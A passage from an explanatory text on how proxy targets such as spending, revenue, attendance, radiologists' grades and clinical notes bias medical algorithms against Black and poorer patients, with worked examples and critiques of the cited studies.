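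E[(L − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(L, Y | X)]

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The difference between the two variance terms is how much Z improves the forecast of *spending*, and it is never negative. The covariance term shows whether the long forecast also tracks *need* among patients alike on X. If the forecast does not track need, or moves opposite to it, all of the improvement in predicting spending becomes added error in predicting need.

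A corollary turns this into a rule for a single input. Suppose the long forecast has the form f(X) + cZ, where c is a constant other than zero. Leaving Z out gives a better estimate of need if

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0

or if E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs. In words, a developer should drop an input that is unrelated to need among otherwise similar patients, or that points one way for spending and the other way for need.

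An input can plausibly have opposite signs when predicting a proxy and the outcome it stands for. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to accumulate the same number of arrests. Distance from a clinic could work in a similar way. If two patients have the same diagnoses on file, the one who lives far from any doctor will probably cost less next year but is more likely to have an undiagnosed illness.

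In the earlier invented example, spending is $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,500 in group B, and a model given only the number of conditions forecasts $1,750 per condition for everybody. Adding a postcode brought the disparity back. Adding last year's bill restores it equally well, because a patient with four conditions and a $6,000 bill must be in group B.

| Inputs | 4 conditions, A | 4 conditions, B | 5 conditions, A | 5 conditions, B |
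|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | $7,000 | $7,000 | $8,750 | $8,750 |
| Number of conditions and last year's spending | $8,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

With the threshold at $7,500, the model that uses only the number of conditions admits everyone with five conditions and nobody with four. This fills 200 places, whereas the original score filled 300. If the hospital lowered the threshold to $7,000 and drew lots for the last 100 places, each group would get 150 places on average, compared with 200 for A and 100 for B under the original score.

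If each condition counts as $1,750 of need, need and spending are in the same units. The short forecast estimates need without error, but it differs from actual spending by $750 for patients with three conditions, $1,000 for those with four and $1,250 for those with five. Adding last year's bill to the forecast removes these spending errors but creates errors of the same size in need. The theorem's covariance term is zero here because patients with the same number of conditions have the same need.

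The corollary is harder to apply to real data, because a developer has to know how an input relates to need, and need is usually unmeasured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or testing the decision under a range of plausible assumptions. Both require knowing how the records were produced, which a developer cannot learn from the prediction task alone.

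They also tried the approach on the artificial patient records released with the 2019 study, training two models to predict future cost. The larger model used 150 predictors covering current health, past spending and demographic details, and the smaller used 128, all about current health. They then compared how many patients with at least three chronic conditions in the following year each model would enrol. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients.

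This is good evidence that more data can make a score worse at its intended task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of past spending. The researchers removed all 22 predictors from the larger model together, including race, which the commercial algorithm never used, so some of the improvement may have come from removing race. The outcome was also a count of recorded conditions, which favours a model built entirely from health records.

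Leaving out past bills would not remove every difference between spending and need either, because a model that predicts cost from diagnoses still learns what each diagnosis usually costs. At the hospital in the 2019 study, differences in which illnesses patients had accounted for $657 of the $1,801 spending gap, and such a model would tend to reproduce that part of the gap in its scores. A hospital might want this if the cheaper illnesses needed less attention, but the cost of treating an illness is a poor guide to how much attention it needs.

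### A commercial score without past bills

Some commercial scores already leave out past spending. An old OptumInsight presentation describes Episode Risk Groups, a model first released in 2001 that bases risk on a person's illnesses and not on how many services the person has had. The actuarial firm Milliman also sells scores that predict cost without using past cost as an input. Milliman's scores make little use of medical procedure codes as well, because patients with the same illness can get different treatment.

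Milliman tested two of these scores for the disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, used 2016 claims to score Medicare beneficiaries and then counted their chronic conditions in 2017. The Black beneficiaries were younger on average, so Rode and Leida compared all 135,247 of them with an equal number of white beneficiaries of similar ages. These are the results for the machine-learning score.

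| Average number of conditions | Highest 1% of scores | Highest 3% | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White beneficiaries | 23.7 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| Black beneficiaries | 23.5 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| Difference | −0.6% | −0.8% | −1.4% |

The gap at the 97th percentile was 26% at the hospital in the 2019 study. Milliman's other score, which uses a form of regression, also showed almost no difference. Rode and Leida drew 10,000 random samples from the data for the machine-learning score, and the difference in the top 3% never exceeded 5%.

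Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past cost helped produce this result, but their figures make that hard to establish. In the age-matched sample, Black and white beneficiaries had almost the same average number of conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, but Black beneficiaries cost more, at $978 a month in 2017 compared with $915 for white beneficiaries. This is the reverse of the spending gap behind the original disparity, so a score that used past cost might also have passed the test. They did not run such a score on the same data.

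The higher cost per recorded condition could be a warning, since one would expect it if Black beneficiaries had more severe illnesses or more illnesses missing from their claims. Milliman had no blood pressure readings or laboratory results to check this. It used its own software to count illnesses from claims, and the scores also came from claims, so both would miss a condition that no doctor diagnosed. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their analysis does not capture such conditions. Milliman was also testing a product it sells, and it excluded people with end-stage kidney disease. The test is some evidence that a cost score need not show the 2019 disparity, but weak evidence about which design choice prevents it.

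### Predicting who will benefit

Every repair so far still assumes that the neediest patients have the most to gain from a care-management programme. A benefit score tries to estimate the gain itself. For a patient with characteristics x, and with emergency and hospital visits as the outcome,

benefit(x) = E[visits without the programme | x] − E[visits with the programme | x]

A conventional risk score estimates only the expected number of visits without the programme. Suppose one patient would make 6 visits without the programme and 5.8 with it, while another would make 3 without it and 1.5 with it. A risk score ranks the first patient higher, but the programme would prevent far more visits by the second.

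Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested this idea among Medicaid patients in Washington State. They point out that a comatose patient on a ventilator has very high expected costs but can gain little from a care manager's phone call. A little help may prevent a crisis for someone who has just started insulin, or whose pharmacy has refused a prescription because of an insurance problem.

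The study took place at primary care clinics in the Providence health system, where the company Waymark provided care management. From May to August 2024, all clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of an emergency or hospital visit. In September, one group of clinics switched to ranking by predicted benefit. Both groups continued to draw from the 30% of patients at highest risk, so the study compared two ways of ordering a high-risk list. The staff who contacted patients did not know which method had produced their list.

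Since no patient's records show outcomes both with and without the program, Waymark's model learned by comparing earlier patients who had taken part with similar patients who had not. It used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides patients into groups to find combinations of characteristics that go with a large or small difference in outcome. The method can adjust for recorded differences between the two groups, but people who answer a care manager's call may also have steadier housing or more trust in doctors, and claims data contain little about either.

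The main analysis covered 9,266 patients, 4,694 at clinics that switched and 4,572 at clinics that did not. Sheth and colleagues measured how visits changed at the clinics that switched and subtracted the change at the others. Before the switch, the adjusted rates were almost identical, at 187.8 and 188.2 visits per 1,000 member-months (a member-month is one person enrolled for one month). Afterwards, the clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113) than the expected 187.5, a reduction of about half.

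That is a surprisingly large effect for reordering a list, especially since randomised trials of care management have had mixed results, with several finding no reduction. Only 2,845 patients, or 31%, completed at least one meeting or call with the programme. Among them, the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If the programme worked only through these patients, the reduction across everyone would be about 64 visits per 1,000 member-months, rather than the estimated 92.4. The two figures are consistent within their margins of error, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the clinics also differed in some other way.

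Providence and Waymark did not assign clinics at random but chose which ones would switch, partly by how ready they were and whether they had enough past data for the model. Sheth and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result if it were associated with both the choice of clinic and the number of visits by a ratio of at least 1.5. They consider an association of that size substantial, but a difference in how well clinics are run could plausibly be that strong. However, they found no significant difference in visits among lower-risk patients, who were not eligible for the programme, which makes it less likely that a general change at one group of clinics explains the result.

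Four of the five authors work for Waymark and hold stock options, and the company earns money from savings on emergency and hospital care. The result could still be right, but a randomised trial by people with no stake in the algorithm would be much more convincing.

Sheth and colleagues report no difference in effect by race or ethnicity, but their study could not rule out a much smaller benefit for Black patients. The estimated reductions were 106.1 visits for white patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 64.7 for Black patients. The confidence intervals overlap, and the interval for Black patients runs from 15 to 114. Even a similar benefit for each patient would not guarantee each group a fair share of places.

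Unlike the 2019 algorithm, the benefit model used race and ethnicity as inputs. This could help if the programme's benefit differs between groups and the model would otherwise predict it wrongly for some of them. But the model can also rank a patient lower because of her race if earlier patients of that race appeared to gain less, perhaps because the programme served them badly.

This outcome has a similar problem to spending, because emergency and hospital visits measure how much care patients use. A patient who seldom goes to hospital can't have a large reduction in visits, however ill she is, so a model trained on visits will predict little benefit from helping her. At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients made more emergency visits than white patients, so the error may not disadvantage them there. It could still disadvantage rural patients, or anyone else who stays away from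 hospital.

Ranking by benefit also favours different patients than changing the target to illness would. Two doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured patients with newer diagnoses, fewer other illnesses, and more trouble with insurance or medication. Only 20.4% of patients in the top third by risk were also in the top third by predicted benefit. Two unrelated rankings would share about a third of those patients, or a fifth if the overlap is counted as a share of everyone in either top third. Among high-risk patients, then, risk appears to have been no guide to predicted benefit.

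If that finding holds elsewhere, the assumption behind need-based scores is wrong for a large share of the patients they select. A hospital would then have to decide whether its programme should serve the sickest people or those it can help most. The 2019 study does not settle that question, because its case against the cost score assumed that equally ill patients have an equal claim to a place. Some hospitals may reasonably keep illness as the standard until there is better evidence on benefit.

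### What the scores predict now

Ranking patients by predicted benefit remains unusual. Sheth and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Medicaid programmes typically select the top 3% to 5% of enrollees with scores that predict future cost, or future emergency and hospital use. The Chronic Illness and Disability Payment System, an established Medicaid score, predicts future spending, according to *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health*. The move towards predicting hospital use still ranks patients by their use of care, but it is probably an improvement for Black patients. In the 2019 experiments, the closest equivalent was the avoidable-cost model, and Black patients' share of the group it selected fell between their shares under the other two models.

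It is harder to find out what happened to the original product. After the 2019 study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, telling it to show that an algorithm called Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model within Impact Pro to be "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but it didn't address whether the algorithm was racially discriminatory.

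Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped a future round of the algorithm's development would include their improvements. Optum does not appear to have announced that it changed the target in the version it sells. Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, a product page that was online in 2024 or later, offers the tool for "predicting future risk" and refers to a person's "predicted needs". Those phrases could equally describe a repaired score or the old one.

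Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the US Senate's finance committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He did not name them, so we cannot tell from his testimony whether Impact Pro was one. He also said many products that predict cost are still sold as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs".

Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes should pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithms predict, and should check the predictions on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. He disclosed to the committee that he had co-founded a company that offers such checks. Developers could keep their trade secrets, because a buyer could run the checks without seeing inside the algorithm. But the buyer would need a record of patients' health that did not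 come from their bills.

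## Relief money, appointment slots and knee X-rays: three other proxies

In the spring of 2020, the US government used a formula based on hospitals' past income to divide emergency money among them. The formula used money as a measure of need, much as the care-management score had, though it involved no machine learning.

### Covid relief shared out by revenue

Congress passed the CARES Act in March 2020. According to *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients*, the act provided $100 billion for hospitals, doctors and other providers, and later laws raised the total to $178 billion. The money was for costs and lost income due to the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services broad discretion over how to divide it, and past revenue became the most important factor.

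Revenue is a rough guide to a hospital's size, and a large hospital has more staff to pay and more beds to fill. But revenue also depends on prices. A patient with commercial insurance usually brings in more money than a Medicaid patient for the same treatment, and an uninsured patient may bring in almost nothing. A hospital can also raise its revenue by dominating the local market or giving patients treatment they don't need.

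*Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) compared the tenth of hospitals with the highest share of Black patients with all the others. Those hospitals earned less per day of patient care, so being smaller or emptier doesn't alone explain the gap. In the care-management case, lower spending mostly reflected patients getting less care, but a hospital's revenue can be low even when its patients get all the care they need, if their insurers pay less for it.

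Researchers from Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley, including two who had worked on the 2019 care-management study, examined the effect on relief payments in a research letter in *JAMA*. KVIA's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*, a CNN report from August 2020, gives the main figures. The researchers used hospitals' 2015 cost reports to estimate what the formula would pay in each of 3,124 counties. The average was $411 per resident, and disproportionately Black counties got $126 more than other counties. But the payments followed past revenue more closely than they followed Covid case counts, and among counties with the same funding, the disproportionately Black ones had more Covid. According to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*, the extra money fell short of what those counties' underlying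 illnesses and strained hospital finances would have justified.

A group can get more money than another and still get less than its fair share. In an invented example, hospitals A and B treat the same number of patients in a normal year, but A's patients have better insurance. The government pays each hospital 2% of its past revenue plus $10,000 for every Covid patient, and B has twice as many Covid patients as A.

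| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Past revenue | $120 million | $80 million |
| Covid patients | 100 | 200 |
| Payment based on revenue | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Payment based on Covid patients | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $3.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Total per Covid patient | $34,000 | $18,000 |

An auditor who looked only at the totals would conclude that the formula favours B. The care-management algorithm invited the same mistake.

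The second payment in the example resembles the "high-impact" payments that the department made, on top of the revenue-based money, to hospitals that had treated many Covid patients. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) examined the relief that 2,709 hospitals had received by early February 2021, an average of $25.7 million each. Hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents got meaningfully more. Without the high-impact payments, Fierce Healthcare reported in its coverage of the study, hospitals treating a large share of Black residents would have received substantially less than others. Relief still fell short for hospitals that treated many Hispanic or underinsured patients.

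This later study is better evidence about where the money went, since the *JAMA* letter relied mainly on estimated payments. The two findings are compatible, though, because hospitals serving Black communities could get more money, as the later study found, and still need more than they got, as the letter found. *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* has a similarly mixed result. Hospitals with more financial assets before the pandemic received more relief, but the largest component of the distribution was the share of a hospital's revenue from Medicaid patients.

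The department defended its use of revenue in a statement that KVIA carried, saying that it had considered other approaches but they would have taken much longer, and that it had delivered $62 billion in 40 days. This is a serious defence, because a fairer formula in July does little to help a hospital that can't meet its payroll in April, and the department already had revenue figures for hospitals of every size. But it applies only to the first payments. The high-impact payments show that the department could get a more direct measure of need, and once it had one, it had much less reason to keep relying on revenue.

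The case shows that this kind of proxy can do harm even without a trained model. Anyone could read that the formula used revenue, but it still took a comparison with Covid cases to find out whom it disadvantaged.

Older subsidies have the same weakness. The federal Disproportionate Share Hospital programmes pay $24 billion a year to support care for low-income patients. Schpero and Chatterjee (2022) explain in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* that the amounts depend largely on how much care these patients use, for example on the proportion of inpatients enrolled in Medicaid. Ethnic minorities often use less care than other people with the same needs, and a hospital gets no extra money for poor people nearby who don't come in for care.

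### Who waits when a clinic double-books

The relief formula and the care-management score both used the wrong measure, but appointment scheduling is a harder case because its measure can be right.

Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so many book two patients into one slot in case one doesn't come. In *predictive overbooking*, a model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and a second program uses those estimates to draw up the timetable. The model's target is attendance, which the clinic can observe for every patient it books. Attendance is exactly the information the schedule requires, so the model doesn't need a better stand-in.

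In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by several of the same researchers, attributes the difference largely to income. Patients on low incomes are more likely to arrive late or miss an appointment, and Black Americans are more likely to have low incomes. A model that predicts more absences among Black patients may therefore be quite accurate.

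The trouble starts with the second program, the optimiser. It searches for the timetable with the lowest value of an *objective function*, which is a formula that scores how bad each possible timetable is. In this field the usual objective is called schedule cost:

schedule cost = a × (all patients' waiting time) + b × (doctor's overtime) + c × (doctor's idle time)

The clinic chooses the weights a, b and c. Double-booking a slot causes the least delay when the two patients are unlikely to both come, so the optimiser tends to put the patients most likely to miss their appointments in double-booked slots or straight after them. Those patients then have to wait if everyone comes. Samorani and colleagues found that the best existing scheduling methods made Black patients at the clinic wait about 30% longer than other patients.

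Schedule cost does not depend on which patients wait. Six patients who wait ten minutes each count the same as one who waits an hour, even if the hour-long waits always fall on the same group. Samorani and colleagues therefore changed the objective but not the forecasts. Their race-aware version replaces all patients' waiting time with that of the racial group that would wait longest, so the optimiser can lower that part of the cost only by shortening that group's wait.

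A hypothetical clinic has three half-hour slots for four patients and always double-books the last slot. The two patients from group B each have a 50% chance of attending, and the two from group A have chances of 60% and 90%. If both patients in the last slot come, one of them, chosen at random, waits 30 minutes and the doctor finishes 30 minutes late.

The weights are all 1, and the waits are averages over everyone booked, with absent patients' waits counted as zero. To keep the two costs comparable, the race-aware version uses the worse-off group's average wait for all four patients.

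| Minutes | Two B patients share the last slot | One B patient and the 60% A patient share it |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, group A | 0 | 2.25 |
| Average wait, group B | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Total wait | 7.5 | 9 |
| Overtime | 7.5 | 9 |
| Idle time | 22.5 | 24 |
| Ordinary schedule cost | 37.5 | 42 |
| Race-aware cost | 45 | 42 |

The ordinary objective pairs the two B patients, so only group B waits. The race-aware objective pairs one patient from each group, so the groups wait equally long on average. This raises the ordinary schedule cost by 12%, because the mixed pair are slightly more likely to both turn up.

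Samorani and colleagues did much better than that. On their data, the race-aware objective eliminated the racial disparity and produced schedules about as efficient as those of the best existing method. A real clinic schedules far more than four patients, so there are probably many timetables that are almost equally efficient, and the optimiser can choose a fairer one.

They also tried methods that didn't use race, but none was both fair and efficient. Shanklin and colleagues describe two options. A developer can delete inputs that correlate with race, such as postcode, income and employment, but this makes both the forecasts and the timetable worse. Or the clinic can reserve some of the good slots for patients with a high risk of absence, whatever their race, but this helps Black patients only to the extent that they are in the high-risk group.

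Kleinberg and colleagues advise predicting as accurately as possible and dealing with fairness when using the predictions, and that advice fits this case well. Changing the prediction target, which worked best for the care-management score, would not help here. The forecasts could also pass a check for calibration by group.

The race-aware objective is also limited, because it compares group averages. In the small clinic, the A patient with a 60% chance of attending now shares the double-booked slot, while the one with a 90% chance still never waits. If poverty is the main reason for missed appointments, the new timetable shifts some of the waiting from poor Black patients to poor white ones.

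### Calling patients instead

A clinic could also use the same forecasts to help people attend. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, discusses a randomised study at a US health system that serves many poor patients. Staff telephoned patients whose predicted risk of absence was at least 15%. Among Black patients, 36% of the group that got calls missed their appointments, compared with 42% of the group that got standard care. Across all patients the figures were 33% and 36%, so the calls improved attendance and narrowed the racial gap.

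Calls address the cause of the problem by raising the attendance rates that made Black patients look like good candidates for double-booking. They don't eliminate it, because more than a third of the Black patients still didn't come. Flagel also notes that nobody has directly compared calling high-risk patients with calling everyone, so it is unclear how much the forecast contributes. A clinic with enough staff to call everyone might do just as well without a model.

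The evidence for overbooking is weaker still. A rapid review that Flagel cites found three studies of overbooking guided by a model, with very low certainty of any effect. Targeted phone calls cut missed appointments by 39% in the typical trial, with moderate certainty. One academic health system examined the no-show model that came with its records software, whose inputs included ethnicity and religion. It rejected using the model for overbooking on equity grounds and tried outreach instead.

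However, clinics still use no-show forecasts to overbook. Flagel calls this a common use, and *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, which describes a model from 2025, presents "strategic double booking" as the purpose of the forecasts. Samorani and colleagues' finding therefore still matters, although it comes from one clinic's data and the size of the disparity elsewhere will depend on how much attendance differs between groups.

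### Knee pain that the X-ray grade misses

Many medical algorithms learn from experts' judgements. A developer collects thousands of scans that radiologists have graded and trains a model to give the same grades. If the experts overlook something more often in one group of patients, the model will learn to overlook it too.

Osteoarthritis of the knee is an unusually good test of this because patients can also report how bad their knees are. Radiologists grade knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe). Its creators developed it in the 1950s in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Researchers had usually taken this to mean that the extra pain came from outside the knee, perhaps from stress or isolation.

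In 2021 a team that again included two researchers from the care-management study tested the other possibility, that the grade was missing something inside the knee. They used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The questionnaire asks about pain during everyday movements and gives a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than other patients, almost all of whom were white, a gap large enough that the median Black patient reported more pain than three quarters of the others.

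The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score for each knee from the X-ray alone. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose images it had not seen. They then measured how much of the gap in pain remained between patients with the same severity, once using the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once using the network's prediction.

| Gap in pain between | No adjustment | Same radiologist's grade | Same predicted pain |
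|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. The network's only input was the X-ray, so the X-ray must contain information that the grade leaves out and that is related to Black patients' greater pain.

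The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed sets of the same size accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. Even the network trained without Black patients did better than the grade, which suggests that the choice of target explains a good part of the improvement.

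### When a clinician's judgement is the target

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, and it performed about as well as earlier systems built for that purpose. Such a network is a success by the usual standard of agreement with experts. But it would also give low grades to the same painful knees that radiologists do, and comparing its grades with those of more radiologists would not reveal this.

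This is label bias, as in the care-management case, but it need not come from patients getting less care. The fault may lie in the scale that every radiologist learns, so an X-ray grade could be wrong even when an excellent radiologist assigns it, and better access to doctors would not correct it.

The remedy is to find an outcome that doesn't depend on the expert's judgement, such as patients' reports of pain. Experts' grades can still be useful in training. The researchers made reported pain the network's main target instead of the grade, but as a secondary task they trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image.

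A low grade can keep a patient from getting treatment, because doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement when the X-ray looks bad, although US guidance requires only some visible damage. The researchers simulated a rule under which surgeons would consider knees with both severe pain and severe disease. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified when the radiologists' grade was the measure of disease and 22% when the network's prediction was, with the same total number of knees counted as severely diseased. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had no record of how surgeons decided and couldn't test whether the newly eligible patients would have done well.

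Later work confirms that surgery follows the X-ray grade. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used records from Emory, a large academic health system, to sort 20,030 patients into three clusters by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One cluster had an average pain score of 8.1 out of 10 but an average grade of only 2.5, and 54% of its patients were Black. Another, older cluster had an average pain score of only 4.0 but an average grade of 2.9, and 29% of its patients were Black. Within a year, an estimated 13% of the first cluster had a knee replacement, compared with 20% of the second.

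Patients whose grade was one standard deviation higher had surgery at twice the rate. For pain, the same difference went with a rate only 5% higher, which could be due to chance. This comparison probably understates the influence of pain, because the statistical model also included the clusters, which were partly defined by pain, but surgery still clearly tracked grade more closely. White patients also had surgery at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients after adjustment for grade, pain, cluster, age and sex, so better grading alone would be unlikely to close the gap. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues had no data on insurance, income or patients' preferences, any of which could account for part of the gap.

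Developers still use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade as a target. In 2026, *AI-based knee osteoarthritis progression prediction* surveyed 1,087 publications and listed automated grading among the main uses of deep learning on knee images, with a median accuracy of 89%. A model of this kind produced the grades in the Emory study.

### Pain from outside the knee

Reported pain is also an imperfect target, because it depends on the person as well as the joint, and the causes outside the joint may be more common among Black patients. Terry, Booker and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Influence of Psychosocial Factors on Pain-Related Brain Responses*, studied 188 Black and white people with knee osteoarthritis. Among the women, everyday discrimination was associated with worse symptoms, apparently through stress and a tendency to expect the worst from pain. *Environmental and sociocultural factors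 are associated with pain-related brain structure* argues that studies have often compared Black and white patients from very different surroundings, which has probably contributed to the disparities they report.

If that is right, a model trained on pain might label stress as joint disease and send people for operations that can't help them.

Some of the evidence that the pain has causes outside the knee is weaker than it looks, because it depends on clinicians' readings of X-rays, the measure in dispute. *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain* (Cutler, Meara and Stewart, 2020) found that knee pain differed markedly by education while these readings differed little. The pain could come from elsewhere, but the readings could equally be missing damage in the knee, as the pain network's results suggest. One of the three economists also worked on the pain network study.

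The network used only an X-ray, and stress does not show up on an X-ray, which partly answers the objection. However, the image might reveal something that goes along with stress, such as the patient's weight, the hospital that took the picture, or race itself. The network could then predict more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong with their knees.

This worry has grown since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models on knee X-rays from the same national collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the models did so with surprising accuracy. A knee's anatomy can't show whether someone avoids these foods, so the models must have relied on other patterns in the images, which researchers call shortcut learning. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers used ResNet18,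 the same type of network as the pain model.

The 2021 team checked for several shortcuts. The network's score predicted pain almost as strongly among patients of the same race, income group and education. Within each weight category, it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did. When the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, its score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The score also predicted whose X-ray grade would worsen over the following years, even among patients who started with the same grade, though the effect was small. A network that had only detected stress or poverty would be less likely to predict this worsening.

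These checks make it very unlikely that the network was only detecting race or the hospital, but they don't show that the whole 43% comes from the knee. A score can contain both real information about the joint and some information about race, and the information about race would shrink the measured gap without explaining it. The 31% result at unseen sites is a more cautious figure, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works at every site.

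Both explanations can be true. Even on the network's measure, 6.1 of the 10.6 points remain unexplained and could come from causes outside the knee. The network also predicts an individual patient's pain poorly, since it accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Nobody yet knows which features of the X-ray it uses, so radiologists can't look for them.

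The disagreement affects the treatment of patients in severe pain whose X-rays show moderate damage. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could identify these patients automatically and refer them early for treatment of pain that arises in the nervous system, instead of repeatedly treating the joint. The 2021 study suggests that many of them have treatable damage that the grade misses. If so, automatic referral based on the grade would steer a mostly Black group of patients away from surgery that might help. The most direct test would be a trial that offered knee replacement to patients with high predicted pain and a low grade.

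## How a patient's group reaches a language model that is not told it

The network that predicted knee pain worked from a single X-ray. A language model used for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, works from text such as a nurse's note or a patient's typed message. Even if the text doesn't state the patient's race, sex or income, it often contains clues to them, and the model's training may have linked those clues to better or worse care.

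### From a note to an urgency level

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). To get a level from a language model, a hospital combines the patient's note with instructions and definitions of the five levels. Software splits this text, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The answer is either the most probable level or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

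Small clues in a note matter most for borderline patients. Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 50% and level 3 a probability of 46%. If changing one word in the note moves three percentage points from level 2 to level 3, level 3 becomes the most probable answer and the patient waits longer. If level 2 had started at 95%, the same shift would not change the answer.

The probabilities come from training, which has up to three stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. If doctors and others have written about some groups' pain with more suspicion, the model can learn that pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an early test in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for different combinations of race and gender. Those models had only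 this first stage of training, so the bias must have come from the text.

A developer may then fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on cases with known answers. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used a model fine-tuned on about 117,000 case descriptions, each with the ESI level that a nurse had assigned. Other studies have found that the levels nurses assign differ by patients' sex, race, language and insurance. Where such a difference is a mistake, the model learns it as the right answer. This is label bias, as with a network trained to copy radiologists' grades.

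Finally, developers collect ratings of the model's answers and train it to give more answers that rate well. A rater will probably notice if an answer treats a patient worse after mentioning that she is Black, but is much less likely to notice that the answer would have been different if she had spelled better. Training on these ratings could therefore remove a model's response to stated race and leave its response to indirect clues. Young and Matthews found a faint sign of the first effect. When they stated the patient's race, 15 of 17 model configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients', by a few hundredths of a point on a ten-point scale. The shift was weaker when only a name indicated race. They suspect that this stage of training is the cause but did not test this.

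A score based on insurance claims is much easier to inspect than a language model. Its developer can list the inputs, remove some, retrain the formula and compare the results, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did. A language model has no race or postcode column to delete. Several words in a note can together suggest a patient's group even if none would alone, and editing the note doesn't change the associations the model learned in training. Looking inside the model helps only partly. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that altering the parts of three models that encode a patient's gender changed their predictions of depression. The encoding of race was more spread out and harder to alter.

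### What a redacted note still reveals

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, measured how much information about race remains in a patient's notes after every mention of it is deleted. They removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and white patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. From the New York notes they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names that revealed race. They then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race. These models were simpler than today's, but how much information remains depends mainly on the notes.

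The best model could distinguish a randomly chosen Black patient from a randomly chosen white patient 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% by guessing. Deleting the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston figure only to 73%.

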